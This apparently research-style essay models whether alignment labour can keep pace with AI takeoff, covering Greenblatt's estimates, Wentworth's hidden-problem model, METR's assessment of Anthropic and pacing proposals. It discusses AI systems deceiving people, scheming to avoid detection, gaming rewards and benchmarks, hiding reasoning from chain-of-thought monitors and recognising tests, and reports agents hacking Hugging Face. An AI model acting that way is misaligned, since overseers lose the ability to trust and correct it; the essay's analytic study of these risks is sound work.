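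A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose checkable work makes up a fraction *f* of research time, AI reduces the time for that part to almost nothing, and the rest takes as long as before. Research then becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. Uneven skills do limit the acceleration, but the limit is 2.5 times if 60% of the work is checkable and 10 times if 90% is.

Alignment research speeds up by the same rule. Let $f_C$ be the checkable fraction of capabilities research and $f_A$ that of alignment research. Faster capabilities research shortens the interval between generations, while faster alignment research raises productivity, so the effective labour available per generation changes by a factor of

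$$\frac{1-f_C}{1-f_A}.$$

If $f_C$ is 60% and $f_A$ is 30%, the factor is 0.57. The 100 researchers who could supply 50 researcher-years per generation would then supply the equivalent of about 29, even though AI had made them 43% more productive. These percentages are invented, but the factor is below 1 whenever capabilities research is easier to check than alignment research. Carlsmith's account suggests that it is, because capabilities research benefits from an unusually wide variety of numerical measures.

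Weak judgement would also limit AI's help with safety. When a Redwood author tried to automate small safety projects, the biggest obstacle was that the AI made poor choices or judged something to be good when it wasn't. Uneven AI skills could therefore give alignment researchers more time but leave them most of the hard evaluation.

Patel says AI companies are betting on the opposite possibility, that enough training on varied checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving ability. If they are right, judgement will improve too, and the main reason to expect a slow takeoff from uneven skills disappears. Patel doubts that they are, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that models trained on short material may do worse on long material. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

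### The kind of checking that alignment needs

Labour-intensive alignment needs outputs that are verifiable in the third sense. People must be able to find out, with reasonable effort, whether a model is safe or a safety method works, and the check has to withstand a model that has learned to exploit it. A machine can do the checking if someone can state the safety property precisely. Otherwise, people have to understand the evidence well enough to judge it.

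Progress tends to be faster when machines can check a model's outputs, because developers can train on them. Outputs that people can understand, or that are informative about alignment, are less closely linked to speed, and are probably more common when progress is slow. Slow progress gives people time to work through a long argument or design a better evaluation, and judgements that take an expert a day to make add little to training. The link changes if researchers turn such a judgement into a score that is quick to compute. Developers can then train on the score, and a model may learn to raise it without becoming safer.

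The Riemann proof is a reason to expect faster progress in fields where machines can check the results, and so to consider slow takeoff somewhat less likely. It should barely change the estimated chance that people will be able to verify alignment research. A forecaster who counts the proof as evidence that outputs in general will be verifiable would therefore overestimate how compatible the four conditions are.

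## Slow takeoff and the difficulty of alignment

Slow takeoff gives alignment researchers more time (*T* in the pace requirement), but whatever slows AI down may also change how much work alignment takes (*L*). Alignment researchers have argued both that a long *T* tends to come with a large *L* and that it tends to come with a small one, mostly in online discussions that rely on reasoning and rough guesses, with very little measurement.

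### Methods that break at a jump

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, describes three possibilities for how hard alignment might be. In the easiest, ordinary training alone gives AI systems goals close enough to human values. In the middle one, prosaic alignment, people can develop methods that work, but unaligned systems remain likely without oversight. In the hardest, only a mathematical proof of alignment would be enough, and nobody can currently produce one. Labour-intensive alignment belongs to the middle possibility, because *L* is close to zero in the easiest and more of the usual work would not help in the hardest.

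Manheim called these possibilities independent of takeoff speed and timing. A commenter disagreed, arguing that much of the pessimism about prosaic methods depends on a sudden jump. Pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky expect AI to reach a core of general intelligence, after which its abilities extend to far more situations. They think whatever had kept the system corrigible (willing to accept correction) would then fail, and the system might start deceiving people immediately, with no intermediate stage for researchers to study. Prosaic methods therefore deserve more confidence if progress is more gradual.

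If AI becomes useful for alignment research only after a jump in capabilities, researchers will also have to prepare for the jump without AI help.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) shows how closely the two expectations go together. It opens with AlphaZero, which overtook all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and argues that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Someone who accepts both points will expect little warning and will want methods that work the first time, which are much harder to develop than methods people can correct as they go.

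Manheim replied that the difficulty of alignment and the time people have to solve it are conceptually distinct, and that neither relates directly to takeoff speed. He also rejected the commenter's side argument that an early arrival of human-level AI implies a fast takeoff. He suggested that AI might advance quickly until it freed people from almost all work, then stall until someone found a new approach, which could lead to a slow or a fast takeoff. Or rising costs might make progress extremely slow, and self-improvement could then be nearly immediate or very slow.

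The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because distinct quantities can be correlated, as height and weight are. The commenter agreed that Manheim was writing about intrinsic difficulty but still thought it correlated with speed, without being sure how closely. When the commenter suggested that prosaic methods might still work after a jump if AI could help with alignment before it, Manheim doubted that such help was compatible with a jump, and so conceded the main step of the argument.

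Part of this correlation may exist only in forecasters' beliefs. The commenter pointed out that people use human evolution to argue both that takeoff will be fast and that alignment will be hard. Human abilities seem to have risen suddenly, which suggests that AI's might too. As human abilities rose, people also began to ignore the goal that evolution had in effect selected for, leaving descendants. If evolution is a poor guide to machine learning, both conclusions lose support. The commenter also thought that logical or physical necessity probably determines the true relationship between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, so the different possibilities reflect human ignorance. On that view, a developer who deliberately slowed down would gain time without making alignment any easier.

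The argument is also more about continuity than slowness. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that continuous progress is preferable even in a relatively fast takeoff, because a jump could suddenly carry capabilities past the existing level of safety. Slow takeoff makes alignment easier in this way only if it rules out large jumps, and a takeoff that lasts six years could still include a large jump within a single week.

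### Hard research on both sides

Eli Lifland, who forecasts takeoff at the AI Futures Project, argued for the opposite correlation in a comment (as elifland) on *The title is reasonable*, Raemon's 2025 defence of the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had suggested that AI systems might do an enormous amount of alignment work before anyone built superintelligence. Lifland replied that if capabilities research has diminishing returns, alignment research probably does too.

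Greenblatt reasoned that in a slow takeoff, each step in capability takes a lot of research labour, possibly because theory and small experiments don't generalise well to large systems and researchers can't easily get around this. Alignment researchers also depend on theory and small experiments, so they would need more labour for each step too. Fast takeoff would then tend to come with easier alignment.

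Suppose 100 researchers have half a year between AI generations and need to do 40 researcher-years of alignment work. They can supply 50, so they keep pace. If all AI research were twice as hard, both the interval and the work required would double, and they could supply 100 researcher-years when 80 were needed. If the original requirement were 60, they would fall short in both cases. When the work required, *L*, grows in exact proportion to the interval, *T*, slow takeoff has no effect on whether people keep pace. A plan that treats slow takeoff as good news is therefore justified only if *L* grows proportionally less than *T*.

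Greenblatt mostly agreed with Lifland but offered a counterexample. If intelligence has a small, simple core that people could find largely from first principles, alignment would be harder and takeoff would presumably be fast. Manheim's commenter had the same possibility in mind. The commenter's argument is compatible with Lifland's because they describe different causes, and the overall correlation depends on which cause accounts for more of the uncertainty.

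A simple formula shows how they combine. Let *h* be the general hardness of AI research and *s* the extent to which intelligence has a simple core, and suppose the two are independent. On suitable scales, the labour available before AI becomes dangerous is *h* − *s*, because hard research delays the danger and a simple core hastens it. The labour required is *h* + *s*, because both make alignment harder. The correlation between them is

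$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_h^2-\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_s^2},$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances of *h* and *s*. A forecaster whose variance for *h* is three times that for *s* gets a correlation of 0.5, which is Lifland's sign. Equal variances give zero, and reversing the ratio gives −0.5, the commenter's sign.

Difficulties that affect only one kind of research would pull the correlation towards zero, and Greenblatt disagreed with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah about how many there are. Shah argued that by the time AI can take over alignment research, capabilities research will also demand good judgement on tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt thought capabilities research would keep its better feedback. AI systems that scheme, or secretly work against their developers, are awkward to study because they try to avoid detection. Shah answered that today's difference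 exists mainly because alignment researchers are waiting for future systems, and that much alignment work doesn't require a real schemer. For instance, researchers can test safeguards on models they have trained to be malicious.

Greenblatt and Shah also disagreed about how often AI-run safety research and capabilities research would fail together. Greenblatt imagined a 10% chance that safety research goes badly wrong while capabilities research proceeds, and a 10% chance of the reverse. Shah thought 20% was very high for the chance that exactly one fails, because the two should usually succeed or fail together unless the problems differ structurally. Most of Shah's points favour a high correlation. Carlsmith's argument that capabilities research is much easier to evaluate than safety research favours a lower one, but a positive correlation still seems more likely than a negative one because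 the two fields share so many methods.

### How correlation moves the odds away from one half

Let *A* be the labour available before AI becomes dangerous and *B* the labour required by then, both measured on a logarithmic scale because estimates of each range over orders of magnitude. Let each have a normal distribution with variance 1, and let *c* be the mean of *A* minus the mean of *B*. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, *c* = 0.5 means that the typical supply is about 3.2 times the typical requirement.

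Alignment keeps pace when the margin *A* − *B* is above zero. The margin has mean *c* and variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)=2-2\rho,$$

so the chance of success is

$$P(A>B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{2-2\rho}}\right).$$

| Correlation between labour available and required | Success if *c* = 0.5 | Success if *c* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
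| 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

A positive correlation between the labour available and the difficulty of alignment narrows the spread of the margin without moving its centre. An optimist, with *c* above zero, expects failure mainly where labour is scarce and alignment is hard, while a pessimist, with *c* below zero, expects success mainly where labour is plentiful and alignment is easy. The correlation makes both combinations rarer, so the optimist should be more optimistic and the pessimist more pessimistic, which Lifland described as extremizing the probability. At *c* = 0, correlation has no effect and the chance of success stays at one half.

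In the one-factor model, a high value of every variable was good, so positive correlation helped any plan that needed all four conditions. Here, a large *A* is good but a large *B* is bad, so Lifland's positive correlation makes slow takeoff and easy alignment less likely to occur together.

The sign of the correlation also affects which dangers a planner should prepare for. Manheim thought that if only provable alignment would work, a slow takeoff would leave some chance of preventing disaster by policing AI development. That combination of slow takeoff and hard alignment is common if Lifland's argument is right, but rare if the commenter's is. Someone who accepts Lifland's argument therefore has more reason to build institutions that can restrain AI during a long takeoff, even if alignment methods come slowly.

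### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimated both quantities. He assumed that an AI company spends 5% of its resources on preventing an AI takeover, in addition to safety work that pays for itself commercially. The company spends nearly all the rest on capabilities and never slows down for long. At some point it builds a "Deferable AI", his term for an AI to which people could hand over all safety work. He asked how likely it was that such an AI, if aligned, could keep its successors aligned.

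He set a threshold for success. If more than 100,000 copies of the AI complete the equivalent of 20 years of serial work before AI becomes three standard deviations more capable, they will have found an alignment method that scales. Otherwise AI takes over. Serial work is work that has to happen in sequence, so more copies can't shorten it. Greenblatt guessed that each copy would work at 40 times human speed, which gives

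$$\frac{20\text{ years}}{40}=0.5\text{ years}.$$

He put the chance that AI would gain the three standard deviations within that half-year at about 65%, which leaves a 35% chance of success. But the AI doing the alignment work would also improve during that time. He assumed that it would work about 3 times as fast if it were one standard deviation better, and about 10 times as fast if it were two standard deviations better. On these assumptions, he calculated that the work would be finished in time if the gain took longer than about 0.05 years, or 18 days, and he raised his estimate of success to about 80%.

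The 18-day figure depends on how the AI speeds up. If the AI works at 40 times human speed for the first third of the period, 120 times for the second and 400 times for the last, the average is 187 and the work takes 39 days. If its speed instead grows smoothly at the same rate until the AI is three standard deviations better, the average is about 355 and the work takes about 21 days, close to Greenblatt's figure. Either way, the time needed falls from half a year to a few weeks.

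The required amount of labour makes a bigger difference. Greenblatt had earlier spoken of a million AI systems working for 100 years each. Oliver Habryka thought this was far too much to expect without slowing down, and pointed out that the new estimate used 50 times less labour. Greenblatt explained that the larger figure was an example of an overwhelming amount and that the smaller one was closer to what he thought would remove most of the risk, but he considered the difference within his margin of error. If alignment took 100 serial years, the same two speed-up calculations would give about 3.5 to 6.5 months. At the upper end of that range, his 65% figure would imply a success rate of at most 35%.

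Greenblatt treated the requirement as fixed, but the margin model can show what happens when it is uncertain. If only *A* is uncertain, an 80% chance means that *c* is about 0.84. Adding equal, independent uncertainty about *B* lowers the chance to 72%. A correlation of 0.5 brings it back to 80%, because the variance of the margin returns to 1, whereas a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 69%. Greenblatt acknowledged that his analysis had left out the correlation, and he called the modelling oversimplified. For someone who starts with his numbers, the correlation matters less than the amount of labour required.

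The 80% also applies only once people have aligned an AI to start from, and Greenblatt was less hopeful about getting that far. He imagined Deferable AI arriving in late 2030, five years after he wrote. Safety research would go at its ordinary speed for three years, then average 2.5 times that speed for a year and 4 times for another year, for a total of 9.5 years of ordinary progress in five. He put the chance of catastrophe at this stage at about 70% if companies allocated their safety effort as he expected, and about 25% if they allocated it ideally. He soon decided that one of the figures behind the 70% was too pessimistic. Multiplying the remaining 30% or 75% by the 80% gives an overall chance of success of 24% or 60%, although he thought other plans and possible slowdowns would improve the odds.

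If takeoff lasted six years, people working at ordinary speed could not finish the work that Greenblatt assigned to AI. They would fall 14 years short of the 20 years of serial work, and even further short of the total labour. One hundred thousand AI copies working for 20 years each would supply 2 million years of labour, while the roughly 600 people whom McAleese counted in technical AI safety would supply 3,600 in six years.

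Slow takeoff therefore helps human researchers mainly before the handover, when they have to make one AI system trustworthy enough to continue the work. An extra year at that stage is a large addition to 9.5. If AI does the alignment work after the handover, a few extra weeks could matter as much as decades of human research, but people would have to rely on work that AI produced far faster than they could check it.

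### More researchers in a slow takeoff

The discussion so far assumes a fixed number of human researchers. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris gives a reason it might rise in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022). In a slow takeoff, powerful AI becomes important before it becomes dangerous, and many alignment problems first appear as faults in ordinary products. Companies have to fix those faults, so they assign many people to them. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, and people who were already worried do most of the research.

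The effect could be large. In the earlier example, 100 researchers supplied 150 researcher-years in an 18-month takeoff and 600 in a six-year one. If the longer takeoff also raised their average number to 300, they would supply 1,800 researcher-years, or 12 times as much labour in four times as much time. Even if alignment took four times as much work in the slow takeoff, as it would if the work required were exactly proportional to the takeoff's length, the ratio of labour supplied to labour needed would still be three times as high as in the fast one.

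However, much of the added labour would go to problems that companies can see. Shlegeris had come to think that developers would adopt simple versions of several alignment proposals by default. A company that trains a system to answer questions will use its existing systems to help evaluate the answers, and having one model argue against another is an obvious next step. He expected the people doing this work to be less cautious and to plan less far ahead than he would like. He advised those already worried to predict what industry would neglect and work on that. If the neglected problems account for most of *L*, tripling the workforce may barely reduce the shortfall.

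### Problems that time does not reveal

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the important problems are the ones nobody will notice. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he describes a portable air conditioner rated 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon, with only four one-star reviews out of 104. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window, so hot air from outside leaks into the house to replace it. The space in front of the machine feels cool, so buyers are satisfied. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the leak, and waiting a few years would not make buyers notice it.

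He thinks alignment is like this. As in the party planner example, AI trained on people's judgements learns to produce what looks good to them. It may also behave well throughout training and badly afterwards, and people can't tell from its behaviour in training whether it will. He argues that people will fix the visible problems anyway, so the extra trial and error that a slow takeoff allows helps mostly with the parts that were already easy.

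Christiano agreed that people can hide alignment problems instead of fixing them even when they have a long time, but he estimated that using a single hose made an air conditioner only 25–30% less efficient and thought this could be a reasonable trade for convenience. Wentworth ran an experiment and concluded in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that two hoses worked about twice as well as one, with large error bars, for an added cost of at most $20. So buyers were probably missing something substantial.

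But specialists already knew about the leaking air, and the US Department of Energy counted it in its official rating over manufacturers' objections. Wentworth complained that the rating gave 80% of its weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, where the leak hardly matters. Alignment researchers are more like the department's engineers than like shoppers, since they deliberately look for hidden faults. The example is therefore better evidence that a problem can persist after it is known than that it can go unnoticed despite more time.

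A commenter on Wentworth's essay made a similar reply. A community of people would be searching for the hard problems, and some problems that escape notice for weeks might come to light within months or years. Wentworth answered with a toy model in which a group can eventually find 80% of the problems and will never think to look for the other 20%. It finds half of the 80% in one week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the next four, and so on. His figures fit the formula

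$$\text{share found after } t \text{ weeks}=0.8\times\frac{t}{t+1}.$$

Some of the problems would be fatal if nobody found them. If each fatal problem is as easy to find as any other and they are independent, the chance of finding them all is this share raised to the power of their number:

| Time spent searching | Share of problems found | Chance of finding all of 5 fatal ones | Chance of finding all of 20 |
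|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 1 year | 78.5% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 79.8% | 32% | 1.1% |
| No limit | 80% | 33% | 1.2% |

Wentworth didn't intend his numbers to be realistic, but they make slow takeoff look more helpful than his conclusion does. With five fatal problems, searching for a year instead of a week raises the chance of finding them all from 1% to 30%, and more time stops helping only after that. Fast and slow takeoff differ in whether people have weeks or years to search. With 20 fatal problems, success is very unlikely however long people search.

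The commenter's argument required only some chance that no fatal problem stays hidden for good. Wentworth thought it would take a miracle for none to stay hidden, which in effect assumes that there are many fatal problems or that a large share of them are hidden. He gives no evidence for either assumption, and the problems may not be independent. If one blind spot hides most of them, the chance that all are findable could be much closer to 80% than to 1%.

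He grants that more time helps people develop mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside an AI system, which could expose problems that experiments miss. He doubts that the extra time has to be spent with weak AI systems, since other goal-directed systems in the world provide about as much feedback. He therefore thinks theorists would benefit about as much from a delay before takeoff as from a slow takeoff of the same length, although experimenters would much prefer the slow takeoff.

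AI could also help with the hidden problems, but Wentworth expects that help to come too late. He considers alignment research and AI research technically similar, so AI should take over both at roughly the same time, and by then it would already be improving itself out of control. Replies to him pointed out that AI that did half the work in both fields could help with alignment earlier, and that a leading developer could direct its systems at alignment first. Wentworth's premise is close to Lifland's, that the two kinds of research respond to labour in similar ways. If takeoff is slow because AI takes over research gradually, the same similarity implies that AI would give alignment researchers partial help for years before it could do their whole job.

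## Automated AI research and deliberate pacing as common causes

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, and in its full form people no longer oversee the process. Recursive self-improvement could end all four conditions within a short time. Deliberate pacing, in which developers or governments hold back AI progress so that safety work can catch up, is an attempt to make several of the conditions true.

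### How automated research could end several conditions together

A plateau caused by a shortage of good ideas or skilled people ends once AI can supply the ideas or do the work. AI helps less with a shortage of chips, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments, although they may find ways to use existing chips more efficiently.

The effect on takeoff is less certain, because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. Say each new generation of AI makes research *b* times as fast, and each step needs *d* times as much research as the one before. At every step, the interval between generations then changes by a factor of

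$$\frac{d}{b}.$$

With a first interval of 12 months, *b* = 2 and *d* = 1.5, the next intervals are 9 months, 6.75 months and about 5 months, and the whole series, however long, fits into four years. If research doesn't get harder, the series fits into two years. But if *d* is also 2, the interval stays at 12 months even as AI takes over more of the work, so automation alone doesn't imply a fast takeoff. Training runs and experiments take some minimum time, which also limits how far the intervals can shrink.

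If progress doubles in speed, a developer can release models twice as often, make each one twice as big a step, or do something in between. Automation can therefore shorten the interval between models or widen the capability gap between them. METR worries about wider gaps, where extreme and risky capabilities emerge suddenly.

Human review falls behind because AI multiplies the output while the number of human reviewers stays the same. If researchers spend a fifth of their time on review and each result takes as long to review as before, five times as much output fills their whole week. At ten times the output, they can review at most half. AI can review the rest, but people then depend on AI reviewers that may miss the same errors.

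In the one-factor model, automated research would be a shared factor that affects every condition in the same direction. The more a forecaster's uncertainty comes from how far automation will go, the more they should expect the conditions to hold or fail together.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

The closest outside look at automated research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised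 if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, which METR says may be lower because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

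Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the acceleration of 2024 may not extend to tasks that are hard to check.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same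 factor. For example, if AI made 55% of the company's research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company as a whole would go about twice as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the choice in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

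The missing evidence matters most for judging whether progress will plateau. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

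The intervals between models are easier to see. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the data that Kaplan published in December, lists internal models from August, September and November. It describes the November model as a marked improvement on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. On either list, a new model appeared every four to seven weeks. One hundred researchers can do only about 8 to 13 researcher-years of work in that time. Some of these models may be closely related and need little new safety work, but the November one probably needs more, judging by its score.

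More researchers can make up for part of the lost time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* records 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, from new hires and existing staff who moved to this work. If the time between generations halved, a company with 77% more people on this work, at the same productivity, would still have about 89% of its former labour per generation. The growth in working weeks picked up only after July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so it may not continue at the same rate.

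A second METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how far outside knowledge can lag behind. According to Anthropic's public report in August, AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just below 2x and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By the time METR published this in November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

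### How much of the research AI can do

Company leaders give different accounts of how much AI has contributed to recent AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, primarily because it is getting better at building the next generation. Pachocki credits OpenAI's 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term research and compute, although he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. They were discussing different companies and different measures, since Pachocki was explaining a fall in pretraining loss and Amodei was writing about capabilities in general. Amodei was also arguing for a slowdown and gave no figures, so METR's estimate deserves more weight than his claim.

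AI is less impressive when it has to do research alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models the task from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed, though this figure is very uncertain. The AI models started from a highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, compared with the 4% or so that $10,000 would buy at the human rate. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

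This test requires AI to come up with good ideas by itself, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly use it as an assistant. A company can go much faster when AI writes the code, runs the experiments and monitors training, even if people still choose what to try. OpenAI's figures fit this division of labour. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by task, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

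In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as evidence against a fast takeoff. The length of task that agents inside OpenAI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that can be graded automatically. This is a good reason to discount extrapolations from benchmarks, though a doubling in seven months on real research tasks is still fast. It is also a reason to doubt that METR's factor of two applies to research that requires judgement.

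Automation has probably shortened the intervals between models but not yet started the self-sustaining process that would end all four conditions. METR thinks capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, so it could be difficult to tell when that process starts. Forecasters have also tended to guess too low. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

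Pachocki thinks the change could be abrupt. He says it is conceivable that pretraining will see a rapid series of advances, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. Machine learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but he notes that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough to make using the full acceleration safe.

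### Limits on pretraining loss

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align each one, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then couldn't deceive or act coherently in the world, and studying them would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. But current models can teach researchers a great deal, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, time is more useful now than it was before takeoff, contrary to Wentworth's view that theorists could use time in either period about equally well.

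To decide how much time to take, OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements. None would cross it until people had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors of a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. He doesn't specify the first limit, but he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects alignment audits to be less reliable at that level, as models become more aware that they are being tested.

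InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), a Russian news report, says Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between model generations. This would give 100 researchers 16 to 25 researcher-years, whether the work needed 10 or 100. If the rule set a milestone instead, *T* in the pace requirement would extend until the work was done. Hard problems would then automatically slow capabilities, creating a positive link between slow progress and verifiable outputs. This works only if developers can't pass the milestone with convincing but mistaken evidence, and much of alignment research is open to that kind of mistake.

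In IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but doubts that loss is the right measure to limit. He argues that a limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Developers would also have an incentive to game the measure, or to turn to reinforcement learning, which raises capability without lowering the loss. If the training tasks have flawed rewards, a model may learn to chase scores or acquire other goals that its developers don't want.

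Kaplan adds that Anthropic's larger pretrained models look better aligned. On the company's automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which could raise the alignment requirement if size causes the improvement. But four models from one company are weak evidence that it does, and Kaplan warns that models' growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison.

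Kaplan concedes that a model with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down in its chain of thought. Limiting pretraining might therefore make monitoring easier by keeping more of a model's reasoning where people can read it. But the same limit could also make training more likely to produce bad behaviour.

A limit slows progress less if developers move effort to methods it does not cover. Suppose a developer's models improve by 12 points a year, 8 from pretraining and 4 from reinforcement learning. Freezing pretraining reduces this to 4 if nothing else changes, but to 10 if the people and chips it frees make up 6 of the 8 lost points through other methods. OpenAI's record suggests that effort moves readily, since its models kept improving while pretraining was flat. Pachocki acknowledges that his measure does not capture reasoning, and he proposed using it with other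 measures. The objection therefore applies mainly to a limit on loss alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports tracking loss as one measure among several, though he notes that companies' figures are hard to compare because their data and tokenizers differ.

Limits on computing power have the same weakness. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a common regulatory threshold. Much of their improvement came from better algorithms, which AI increasingly helps to find. He wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵, although he expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Caputo warned in early 2025 that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies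 turned to other methods.

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures in which developers would run capability benchmarks after all training is complete, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, admit outside auditors, and wait before using a frontier model to develop its successor. Limiting both the finished model and the research process leaves developers less room to shift effort to areas without limits. But benchmarks miss abilities that nobody knows how to test, so even this combination would constrain testable skills more firmly than judgement or deception.

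### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic has tried two forms of pacing on its own. InfoCity reports that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next flagship model by six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. During the delay, it transferred more than 100 specialists to security and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its infrastructure. It also introduced a 14-day wait between training a new frontier model and using it to speed up further development.

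The training delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's rivals keep working and the delayed run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

The value of the delay therefore depends on what researchers need the time for. One hundred people gain about 11.5 researcher-years before the next model exists, which is useful if they must prepare for that model. But if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only one week, for example, they gain less than 2 researcher-years before those capabilities arrive. The gap may also grow. Anthropic's models had been improving by 29 points a year on its index, so six weeks of research that goes into the delayed model instead of an earlier one could make it up to 3 points stronger. A single short pause can thus lengthen an interval and enlarge a gap without slowing takeoff much.

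The 14-day wait targets recursive self-improvement directly, but the company can still use the previous model in the meantime. If the newest model makes research twice as fast, its predecessor makes it 1.8 times as fast, and new models arrive every six weeks, the wait lowers the average speedup from 2 to about 1.93. The wait slows research more when successive models differ more. It could also help safety researchers get ahead if they may use the new model during those two weeks and capabilities researchers may not.

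### What competition does to the four conditions

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement warns that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

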